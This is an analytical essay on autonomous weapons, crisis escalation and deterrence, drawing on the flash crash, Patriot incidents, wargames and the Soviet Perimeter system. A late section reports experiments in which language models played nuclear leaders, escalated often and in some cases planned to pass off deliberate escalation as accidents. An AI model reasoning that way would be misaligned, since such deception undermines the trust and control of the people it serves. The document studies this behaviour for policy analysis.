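At 2:45:28, when buy orders had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, though traders could still place or cancel orders. Prices steadied when trading resumed and had nearly recovered by 3:08. The pause did not cover individual shares and funds, and more than 20,000 trades in them went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. Regulators also introduced a five-minute halt for individual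 shares whose price moves 10 per cent within five minutes, as CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains.

The five-second pause worked because every E-mini trade goes through one exchange's computers. The exchange could stop everyone at the same instant, so no trader lost out by stopping. Altmann and Sauer stress that under international anarchy nobody has that power over two armies. A government could program a five-second pause into its own swarm, but the enemy's drones would keep shooting. It could telephone the other government to propose a ceasefire, but not in five seconds. Nor could anyone reverse the sinking of a ship afterwards, as an exchange can cancel a trade.

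### Where a battle differs from a market

A computer can send thousands of sell orders in a second at almost no cost. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes 100 seconds to cover 30 kilometres and can be used only once. The quarter-second responses in the example above would require swarms that carry guns and fly within a few hundred metres of each other. Two swarms of 500 single-use drones each can make at most 1,000 attacks between them, however fast their software is, so their fight would probably end when they ran out of drones.

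Losing two swarms in a few minutes would be expensive, but it would lead to war only if the fighting spread to forces that wait for orders, and leaders can refuse to give those orders. After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved air strikes but called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Leys also expects less public pressure for revenge when a drone is lost than when a pilot dies. He adds that, for the same reason, leaders may send drones where they would not have sent pilots, which could make such incidents more frequent.

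CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* offers some experimental support for the view that leaders would hold back. In 2023 its researchers ran a crisis game between two fictional nuclear powers with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They divided the players at random and told only one group how far the rival had adopted artificial intelligence. The two groups' first responses did not differ significantly, and both looked for ways to slow down and talk. With only 29 players, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The players also took turns and discussed each move first, so the games did not test how leaders react to a clash that is over before they meet.

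Leaders can only respond to what their officers tell them. In August 1964, false radar returns in bad weather led American officers in the Gulf of Tonkin to report a North Vietnamese torpedo boat attack that almost certainly never happened. President Johnson ordered air strikes, and Congress authorised a wider war within days. CNAS considers this perhaps the best example of a partly inadvertent escalation, but notes that some American leaders wanted to get more involved anyway. An automated clash would leave real wreckage and perhaps dead sailors, which would make restraint harder than it was in 1964.

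### Patriot batteries in Iraq

In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied jets, which shows how the early steps of the chain can happen with an existing weapon. In March of that year, a battery's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and showed it flying straight at the battery. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities* explains that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world. FlightGlobal reported that the British inquiry also blamed a suspected power failure in the jet's identification equipment, the rules for opening fire and the battery crew's training.

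The crew had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to fire early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation concluded the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, so following the rules was enough to cause the accident, as in the flash crash.

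John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot crews' vigilance after these incidents, wrote that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", according to Breaking Defense, which also reports that 2 of 11 Patriot launches brought down allied aircraft. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines earlier causes, in how armed forces buy and develop software. If the fault lies there, better training would have a limited effect, because a crew cannot rewrite the system's criteria for identifying a missile in a minute.

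A less famous incident comes closest to the exchange that Altmann and Sauer fear. The day after the Tornado's loss, another Patriot battery apparently locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf and prepared to fire. The F-16 fired first and destroyed the battery's radar dish, as *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces Again* (2003) recounts. Nobody was hurt. A machine's mistake had drawn a real attack, but the exchange ended there. The battery had lost its radar, and both sides belonged to the same coalition and could sort out what had happened. There seems to be no public record of two automated forces repeatedly answering each other's fire by mistake, so that part of the chain is still a prediction.

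### A ceasefire that does not reach the submersibles

The last of Leys's five scenarios about autonomous weapons in a crisis is set during a period of tension in the South China Sea. An autonomous American combat aircraft identifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and attacks it. Both machines are destroyed, along with the logs that might have explained their actions. Each government accuses the other of starting the fight, and war breaks out.

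In the first days each side destroys many of the other's communications satellites and command posts in the Pacific. Before losing its own, the United States orders a few stealthy autonomous submersibles to patrol the South China Sea and sink any Chinese warship they meet. Two weeks later the United Nations brokers a ceasefire so that the two sides can negotiate. One of the submersibles, which cannot learn of the ceasefire, sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Strait of Malacca. American officials have to admit that they cannot recall the others until they have replaced the satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

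The beginning of the story is less convincing than the rest, because Leys does not explain why two governments would go to war over one aircraft and one radar. Uncertainty about fault could just as well help them avoid war. Leys himself writes that "if there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb" in another scenario, where a Russian battery shoots down a Turkish jet. Russia suggests that the software malfunctioned, and the United States, which does not want to fight Russia, can accept the explanation.

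The sinking of the cruiser is more believable, because it requires only that the submersibles lose contact. It also damages the talks, because a government that offers a ceasefire has to promise that its attacks will stop, and the United States cannot make that promise. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), which Horowitz wrote with Scharre, draws a comparison with the Battle of New Orleans. British and American troops fought it in January 1815, two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic.

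### Keeping the swarms apart

The simplest remedy is to keep opposing forces far apart. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 300 metres in six seconds but takes five minutes to cover 15 kilometres, which gives people time to check what is happening and call someone. Each side can also use radar to see whether the other is keeping its distance. CNAS lists position and movement among the things rivals can verify, but they cannot verify how a drone will respond to an attack.

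It is hard to decide where to draw the line, because swarms are most likely to meet in waters or airspace that both governments claim, and CNAS warns that a government may see staying out as weakening its claim. Fixed distances also help less against missiles, since a missile travelling at 900 metres a second crosses the same 15 kilometres in 17 seconds.

### Limits built into the response

Horowitz and Scharre also discuss a "shoot-second posture", under which autonomous weapons never fire unless something has fired on them. If every state adopted it, no swarm would open fire merely because another had turned sharply. But a drone that misidentified a glint as a rocket flame would respond as if it had been fired on, and so could fire the first shot. A stricter rule would let a swarm fire only after it had lost a drone. A swarm of cheap drones could absorb that loss, but a ship's crew would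 hardly accept an equivalent rule.

A cap on return fire would limit escalation after a mistaken shot. Suppose both swarms start by firing an average of 1.2 shots for each one they receive, and one government limits its own swarm to 0.5. The product *mn* falls from 1.44 to 0.6, and a mistaken shot then leads to about four to six shots instead of hundreds. The rival does not have to agree to the limit or even know about it.

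A swarm limited to answering only half the shots fired at it would probably lose to one that attacks on purpose. Commanders will therefore want to be able to lift the limit, and they are most likely to do so in a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous.

Weapons that lose contact need a different limit, such as a timer that disarms them. A Hague convention of 1907 similarly prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. A one-hour limit would make Leys's submersibles useless, but a navy could set the timer for a few days and accept that the patrol would end even if the war had not. CNAS also recommends a signal to show that a state has lost control of a craft. That could work for a drone in peacetime, but in a war the signal would reveal a submersible's position, and it would soon be destroyed.

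### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The older agreement required ships and aircraft to avoid dangerous manoeuvres and set up regular meetings between the two navies. A new one could include notice of where autonomous systems will operate, rules for how they behave near others, visible markings and a hotline. Software would be less likely to misread predictable movements, and officers who knew each other could resolve an incident faster afterwards. The agreement would do little during the few seconds of the exchange unless it also limited how the weapons respond.

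The 1972 agreement made collisions fewer and less severe but did not end them. In 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships. The agreement is also poorly suited to drones. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then collided with it. CNAS (2024) points out that this would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

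Rules of this kind also fail if obeying them is too dangerous. Older laws of naval war required a warship to stop a merchant ship and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this was an easy target, and the rules collapsed in the First World War. A rule that makes a drone wait while its enemy shoots could fail for the same reason.

### Adopting the rules without China

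In 2023, CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, tested several sets of rules in a tabletop wargame. In the scenario, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands, and the United States had sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of uncrewed systems. Groups of experts imagined how the crisis would develop with different safety measures already in place, according to *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* by Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund the project.

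The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them. Thomas Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, gave three reasons in Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. The United States would give up little, because it would probably program its drones that way anyway. A public declaration would put pressure on China. And even if Chinese drones behaved dangerously, American ones would not add to the confusion.

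The last reason is the strongest, and it matches the calculation for the capped swarm, in which restraint by one side is enough to stop the exchange. The first reason partly weakens the case for the proposal, because a rule that only describes what American drones would do anyway doesn't make them safer, though it may make them easier for China to predict. The game is modest evidence because it used no real software and recorded only what experts thought the machines and governments would do.

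CNAS expects that one or both governments might set the rules aside in a full-blown crisis. Its proposals would let either government suspend any measure at any time, except a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft and submarines.

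## How to deter a state whose weapons act without supervision

Safety rules like those CNAS proposes suit governments that want to avoid a clash, but deterrence has to work on a government that may want one. Deterrence requires someone who cares about the consequences of an attack and can still hold back. A drone flying without a radio link does not care whether it survives, so threatening to destroy it achieves nothing, especially if it carries a warhead and would destroy itself anyway.

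The same is true of a missile in flight, but governments could still deter the people who launch missiles. People who deploy autonomous weapons may know much less when they decide. A leader who orders a missile launch knows the target, whereas a commander who switches on an autonomous submersible for a month's patrol doesn't know which ships it will meet, or whether the two countries will be holding peace talks when it meets them. The last chance to change the commander's mind may therefore come weeks before anyone knows which attack needs deterring.

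### Four chances to restrain a weapon

| Stage | What people decide | What can still prevent an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Which targets and signals the software recognises | Bargaining with the government that orders the weapon, or threatening it |
| Deployment | Where the weapon waits | Threatening leaders with a response to the move |
| Activation | Whether to switch it on, where and for how long | Threatening leaders or commanders with retaliation |
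| Engagement | Nothing, if the force is unsupervised | Only the limits that its makers built in |

Months can pass between these stages. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) describes a Chinese concept called "latent warfare", in which autonomous weapons are placed near important targets before a war and attack only after someone activates them. Until then, the threat of retaliation can deter Chinese leaders as well as it did when the weapons were at home. But a rival that discovered the waiting weapons might not rely on that threat, since the weapons could strike very soon after activation.

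Leaders and commanders can sometimes still make decisions after activating a weapon. A captain can take a Phalanx out of automatic mode after its first burst, and a government can stop sending drones after the first wave. If each drone flies for an hour and the army launches a new batch every day, leaders make 60 decisions in 60 days, and a threat made after the first launch can still influence the later ones. If they send a submersible on a 60-day patrol without a communications link, they make only one decision. A fast weapon that stays in contact can therefore leave more opportunities for deterrence than a slow one that does not, even though nobody can stop an individual attack by either.

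Once a weapon is out of contact, an opponent can influence it only through its sensors. Suppose the weapon attacks a convoy only if its software estimates the chance of success at more than 30 per cent. Extra escorts and decoys might bring the estimate down to 20 per cent, and the weapon would turn away. This resembles deterrence by denial, but the opponent doesn't know the threshold, and there may not be one. The makers of a cheap single-use drone, for example, have little reason to program it to save itself.

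### When attacking costs fewer lives

Suppose an attack would gain a government 10, and it sees a 50 per cent chance of losing 30. The expected loss is 15, so it holds back. If machines replace its soldiers, the possible loss might fall to 15 and the expected loss to 7.5, which is too little to deter it. The defender would then have to make the loss more than 67 per cent likely or raise it above 20.

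Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that autonomous weapons will make war more likely because they put fewer soldiers at risk. A strong state that attacks a weak one will face less opposition at home if few of its soldiers die. Between equally strong states, they expect more small clashes, any of which might grow. They deliberately assume that the weapons will comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than soldiers would, so better software would not solve the problem. They think it would make the problem worse, because more capable weapons can replace more soldiers.

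They also expect weaker states to look for other ways to hurt an aggressor, including terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians. In the example, these methods would raise the possible loss back above 15. Deterrence might survive, but the risk would shift from soldiers to civilians.

The proposed remedy is to keep a substantial number of people on the battlefield. This follows from the argument, but it would require a government to endanger its own troops to make its wars less attractive. An aggressor would have no reason to agree, and a country defending itself would have good reason to refuse.

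Casualties restrain some leaders much more than others. The United States decided to withdraw from Somalia after 18 of its soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993. In 1999 NATO governments that were reluctant to send ground troops bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat. Both cases support Simmons-Edler and colleagues. But Russia kept attacking in Ukraine in 2025 despite hundreds of thousands of casualties. Replacing soldiers with machines presumably matters less to a government that already accepts such losses.

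RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, uses a game-theoretic model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. It finds three ways autonomous weapons could make war more likely: by improving an attacker's chance of winning, reducing the economic cost of fighting or increasing the political benefits. None of these effects is certain, and each would add only a little to the temptation to fight. The dissertation also finds that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for an intervention, while moral arguments had the most influence. This is some evidence against the idea that voters will welcome a war fought by machines, though Russians have good reasons not to speak frankly about war.

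The calculation also ignores that the defender may be more willing to fight back if it, too, would lose mostly machines. If this raises the chance of retaliation from 50 to 70 per cent, the attacker's expected loss rises to 10.5, just enough to deter it again.

Another RAND study, from July 2025, was more optimistic about AI and war in general. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the study's assessment that "AI's net effect may tend toward strengthening rather than eroding international stability". On the question of losses, the best reason for such optimism is that a state that expects to lose little in a war is usually wrong. Machines can spare soldiers in the opening battles, but they don't protect cities, trade or the government from an enemy that can hit back. If one side runs out of machines first, its people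 have to fight or surrender.

But an illusion can still start a war, because leaders decide based on the losses they expect. Russian leaders apparently thought in February 2022 that they could take Kyiv within days. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, makes a similar point about technologies that make war look swift, decisive or unlikely to bring heavy losses. A defender facing such an opponent has to convince it beforehand that its losses would be heavy, which is harder when the opponent has never used its newest weapons against a comparable enemy.

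### Whether a weapon can recognise a warning

Deterrence also depends on communication. A state has to tell its opponent which action it will punish, and that stopping will prevent the punishment. Human leaders often misunderstand such messages, but they can ask what an ambiguous move meant.

*The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (Laird, 2020) describes two mistakes that software might make. An army that reduces its fire to make room for talks might look weak to a weapon programmed to exploit every opening, which would then attack harder. An army that advances to show resolve might look as if it were about to attack. In both cases the software could measure the army's actions perfectly and still misinterpret them, because their meaning depends on what diplomats have recently said.

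In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island surrendered to a small American Pioneer drone by waving white cloth at it. They had learned that a battleship usually opened fire soon after a Pioneer arrived. The drone's human operator could see through its camera that they were surrendering. An autonomous drone trained only to recognise vehicles and weapons would not have recognised the surrender.

Two states could agree on a coded radio signal that makes a weapon break off its attack. But if the signal worked reliably, an enemy that wanted to keep fighting could send it whenever it was losing, move its forces to safety and start again. The laws of war prohibit abusing a white flag in this way because people can use it for the same deception. A human commander who sees a white flag can watch what the enemy does next and change the order, but an unsupervised weapon needs a rule in advance for responding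 to deception. If it ignores the signal after one deception, it may also ignore the next enemy who really wants to stop.

Human commanders do not set a very high standard for autonomous weapons to beat. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges near a Soviet submarine, B-59, to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow what the signal meant, but the submarine's crew apparently never received the message. By some accounts the captain thought war had begun and considered using a nuclear torpedo before other officers calmed him down. Software loaded with the list of signals would have recognised the charges and would not have panicked, but someone in Moscow would still have had to supply the information that apparently never reached the crew.

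### An order or a fault

Faulty weapons undermine the promise that a state will be safe if it holds back, because the state may suffer retaliation for an attack it never ordered.

The government in the earlier example would gain 10 from attacking and face a 50 per cent chance of losing 30, so attacking would leave it 5 worse off on average. But there may also be a 40 per cent chance that one of its weapons will attack by mistake during the crisis. If a mistaken attack gains the government nothing and is as likely to draw retaliation as an ordered one, holding back would leave it 6 worse off on average, so it would do better to attack. With these numbers, deterrence fails once the chance of a mistaken attack exceeds one-third. That is a very high chance for one weapon, but perhaps not for a large force in a crisis that lasts for months.

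The victim could choose to retaliate only when it is convinced that someone ordered the attack, but a government could then order one and blame the software. If the victim accepts this excuse half the time, the chance of retaliation falls from 50 to 25 per cent and the expected loss falls to 7.5, so the government expects to gain more than it loses by attacking. Blaming the software helps to avoid a war in Leys's scenario of the Turkish jet, but it would be just as useful to a government that had planned the attack.

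President Kennedy faced a similar problem in October 1962, when he announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States. It would not matter whether Moscow, a local commander or the Cubans had fired it. Applied to autonomous weapons, such a policy would give an opponent's leaders a strong reason to test their weapons carefully and keep them switched off in a crisis. It would influence people when they design and activate the weapons, while they can still respond to the threat. However, it could commit a government to starting a war over a genuine fault, and the opponent might doubt that the government would do so.

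For most incidents, a smaller penalty would be more believable. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The United States called it a mistake and in 1996 agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. A government could demand compensation after every attack by an autonomous weapon and insist that the owner withdraw that type of weapon until it fixes the fault. This would penalise both carelessness and false excuses without requiring anyone to prove what the software was doing.

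### RAND's wargame

RAND researchers tested some of these problems in a wargame set in a future East Asia. China was the dominant power, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All of them had autonomous weapons and AI. Junichi Fukuda, in a December 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation that funds policy research, gives the main moves:

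1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser, but the carrier was so old-fashioned that this made little difference.
2. Japan and the United States held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to operate fully autonomously. China only watched.
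3. On its AI's advice, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with people aboard.
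6. China fired missiles at the allied fleet, causing damage and casualties. The fleet withdrew and China declared victory. The American side said that if the game had gone on, it would have considered attacking China's carriers.

In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, who led the research, said her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. But the first human deaths in the game "really raised the temperature", and play changed afterwards.

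*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, RAND's 2020 report on the game, suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. In the game, China could shoot down a drone without killing anyone, so it had less reason to fear the response. During the Cold War, American soldiers in West Berlin were far too few to stop a Soviet attack, but everyone understood that the United States could hardly ignore their deaths. An uncrewed garrison would be a weaker guarantee, unless its owner had some other reason to fight over it. The report adds that an ally might not see the replacement of crewed forces with machines as a weaker commitment. Both findings could hold, since an ally may believe a promise that an enemy is still willing to test by attacking machines.

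The players also tried to show resolve by changing how autonomously their systems operated. It is unclear from the Chinese response to the exercises whether this worked, because China might have held back anyway. RAND concluded from the game that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, particularly signals of de-escalation.

In the game Fukuda describes, Japan and the United States mostly left decisions to people and sent machines into danger. China relied more on machines for decisions but still had crews on its ships and submarines. RAND considered the allied arrangement less likely to escalate, because people could reconsider and had less reason to retaliate for a lost machine. Under the Chinese arrangement, decisions were hard to explain, and losses were hard to forgive because they could include people. But it gave China the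 initiative, since the more cautious allies spent much of the game reacting.

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In Fukuda's account, though, several of the important steps look slow and deliberate. A blockade lasted for days, and people chose to sink the submarine. The more visible causes are advice that the other side could not understand and a low threshold for attacking machines. Both would matter even if the weapons were no faster than today's. The game revealed a route to war that begins with attacks that kill nobody, but one game with one set of players can't establish how often any of this would happen.

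### Language models as leaders in nuclear crises

Several recent experiments replaced the human players with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These experiments may not directly show whether threats can deter a machine.

In 2025 Kenneth Payne of King's College London and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had AI models make almost 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited opponents that cooperated, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it lowered their scores.

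Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, then simulated nuclear crises. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced its intentions, and could lie about them.

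At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached a given level or went beyond it:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
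| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear threat or attack, and only 18 per cent of the time after nuclear use. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, and no model chose any of them.

GPT-5.2 lost all its games against other models when there was no deadline, because it stayed cautious while its opponents escalated. With a deadline, it won 75 per cent of its games. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, an opponent that had studied GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have badly misjudged it.

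Payne's game also simulated faults. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only the model that had made the choice learned that this was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Some models planned to take advantage of their own accidents. One reasoned that an accidental escalation might provide cover for a deliberate one, much as a government might blame its software for an escalation it intended.

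A much larger study had less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models in thousands of variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, but threatened it in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

The two results differ partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers and Payne counted whole games. An average game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 32 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The rest of the difference probably arises because Payne's models were trying to beat an opponent that fought back, while Jensen and colleagues' models answered one multiple-choice question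 at a time.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the goal matters most. They placed AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear states and let them choose their own aims. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. They ran each version only a few times, and they had the players write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they can't say which feature of the game explains the difference from Payne's results.

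The models are also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model sometimes chose a nuclear option and sometimes did not. Models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

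All this is weak evidence about weapon software. The program in an attack drone compares camera images with the targets its makers trained it to find, and steers. It doesn't calculate how its actions affect its reputation or whether the enemy is bluffing, so it can't defy a threat. The language models played national leaders, the people deterrence is supposed to influence. Their behaviour also changed with the goal, the deadline and the list of options, all of which would be different in a weapon.

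The experiments are more relevant to the advice leaders receive before they activate anything. A government might ask a language model for options in a crisis, as China's players consulted their AI in RAND's game. If the model's options never include a concession, its users may overlook one, and a rival's attempt to offer them a way out could fail even though people still make every decision.

### A blockade that follows a known rule

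Sacks, a captain in the US Marine Corps Reserve, sets out the conditions under which autonomous weapons could make deterrence more stable. A frightened commander may fire too early or not at all. A machine that follows a known rule does neither, so its opponent can learn exactly what to avoid.

His example is a naval blockade. The defender's uncrewed ships operate permanently in autonomous mode and attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. The aggressor approaches with crewed ships. The outcome depends on whether the blockade works predictably and whether the defender has convinced the aggressor that it does:

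| Case | Works predictably? | Aggressor convinced? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwire deterrence | Yes | Yes | The most stable case: both sides know what crossing the line will do |
| Tripwire bluff | No | Yes | Stable until the aggressor discovers the truth |
| Single-side uncertainty | Yes | No | The aggressor may cross because it doubts a blockade that works |
| Brinkmanship deterrence | No | No | Neither side knows what will happen |

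An aggressor decides whether to cross a blockade based on how likely it thinks an attack is, which may differ from the blockade's real reliability. Suppose getting through is worth 10 to the aggressor and coming under attack means a loss of 30, so it should cross only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 25 per cent. If the blockade would attack 95 per cent of the time but the aggressor believes the figure is 20, it crosses and almost certainly loses its ships. If the blockade would attack only 20 per cent of the time but the aggressor believes the figure is 95, the bluff works and it stays away.

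Sacks therefore wants states to test such weapons openly. A defender whose weapons already work could move from single-side uncertainty to the stable case by letting its rival watch the tests. He acknowledges that an unpredictable weapon may also frighten an opponent, but thinks revealing a new capability may deter more than hiding it. The rival may also suspect that the defender has something better in reserve. He argues that American and Chinese secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the weapons are for attack or defence, which pushes the two countries towards Jervis's "doubly dangerous" world.

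Openness is risky because a rival that watches the tests may discover what the software fails to recognise. But with the numbers above, the defender only has to convince the aggressor that the chance of an attack is above 25 per cent, and a few successful demonstrations could do that without exposing the code. It is much harder to demonstrate that the blockade will leave alone every ship that stays outside the line, because that would take thousands of uneventful encounters, in all weathers and with every kind of ship.

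The aggressor also has to believe that nobody can switch the weapons off. The Lowy Institute retells Horowitz's imagined version of the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which American ships automatically fire at any Soviet ship that breaks the blockade. Soviet leaders might still have thought the Americans were bluffing about the automation.

A rule can be a bad one even if everyone believes it. The aggressor could send an empty ship across the line to use up the defender's missiles, or wait until a ferry full of passengers strayed over it. In the real blockade of Cuba, when the Soviet tanker Bucharest reached the American line on 25 October 1962, Kennedy let it through because it was unlikely to be carrying weapons and he wanted to give Moscow more time. A blockade that attacked every foreign ship within a set distance would have fired on it. Sacks's tripwire therefore best suits waters with almost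 no civilian traffic, and very few of the straits and ports a navy would want to blockade are like that.

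## Threats made credible by handing them to machines

Kennedy could let the Bucharest through because he had kept the decision for himself. But keeping the decision makes a threat harder to believe when carrying it out would be ruinous, because an opponent can expect a sensible leader not to do it. The United States had promised to defend France, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and in 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked Kennedy whether it would really trade New York for Paris. Soviet leaders might doubt that an American president would lose an American city to defend a French one.

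A leader may gain from making a threat but will not want to carry it out later, and the opponent knows it. This is a *commitment problem*. Schelling argued that a leader can make the threat credible by giving up the power to hold back, or by creating a danger that neither side fully controls. Autonomous weapons offer a new way to do either.

### A game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and whoever swerves loses. The table shows what one government gets in a version where two governments both want something worth 10 and each would lose 10,000 in a war.

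| | Rival yields | Rival stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Government yields** | 5 | 0 |
| **Government stands firm** | 10 | −10,000 |

A government should stand firm if it is sure its rival will yield, and yield if it is sure its rival won't. Each therefore wants to convince the other that it won't give way. Saying so proves little, because both can say it. A driver heading straight at another car can prove it by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other driver, who can then only swerve or crash. If both drivers do this at the same moment, they crash. The advantage goes to whoever commits first, so two governments that understand this may both rush to commit.

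The commitment can work without being certain. With these numbers, a government should yield if it sees more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance that its rival will stand firm. Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance" relies on this. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountaineers roped together. Neither can believably threaten to jump, since both would die. But a climber who moves closer to the edge makes a fall more likely, and the other may give in before anyone slips. Both run this risk, so the one who can tolerate more of it wins.

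Governments can also raise the risk of war by putting missiles on high alert, staking their reputation on a public threat, or letting junior officers launch without asking, but in each case somebody still has to decide to fire. Software could remove that last decision, because a program carries out its instructions whatever the consequences unless its programmers have designed it to take them into account. Dan Reiter, who thinks states usually prefer to keep their freedom to back down, calls handing the decision to a machine perhaps the most extreme way of tying one's hands.

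### What the rival has to believe

An automated threat deters a rival only if the rival knows about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if a nuclear weapon hits Soviet soil. Because the Soviet Union has not yet announced the machine, it does not deter a deranged American general from ordering a bomber attack that sets it off.

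The rival must also believe that nobody can switch the machine off, which is hard to prove with software. An army can show that it has burned the bridge behind it, but a government can add an off switch as soon as the inspectors leave, and the rival knows that it would want to. *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, by Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, borrows an image from the strategist Herman Kahn and compares such a government to a driver who has torn out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window.

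A government could try to make its claim more convincing with a test, a public announcement that would be embarrassing to take back, or a private message. (Players in RAND's wargame tried something similar when they changed how autonomously their ships operated.) None of these rules out a hidden switch, but the rival only has to think there might not be one. In the game above, even a very small possibility was enough.

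Finally, the rival must believe that the machine will fire only if the rival crosses the line. This requirement conflicts with the previous one, because an off switch is the best protection against a false alarm. A government that removes the switch to prove its resolve also gives its rival a reason to fear an unprovoked attack.

### Perimeter

The closest any country is known to have come to such a machine is the Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* pieces together how it was meant to work from interviews with former Soviet officers:

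1. Soviet leaders would switch the system on in a crisis.
2. Sensors would look for the light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still reach the General Staff in Moscow.
4. If no order to halt came within a set time, which accounts put at anything from 15 minutes to an hour, the power to launch would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker.
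5. Those officers could send up rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting launch codes to the missile silos.

Much of this is disputed. Some former officials said the Soviet Union studied a dead hand, and possibly developed one, but never put it into service. They may have meant a fully automatic version. Others confirmed that Perimeter was active but were vague about how much of it was automatic. In Horowitz's 2026 article, the communication rockets seem to go up as part of the handover, without waiting for an officer in the bunker to launch them. The officer would then matter less, although the order would still have gone to people and not to a computer alone. Some version of the system may still be in use.

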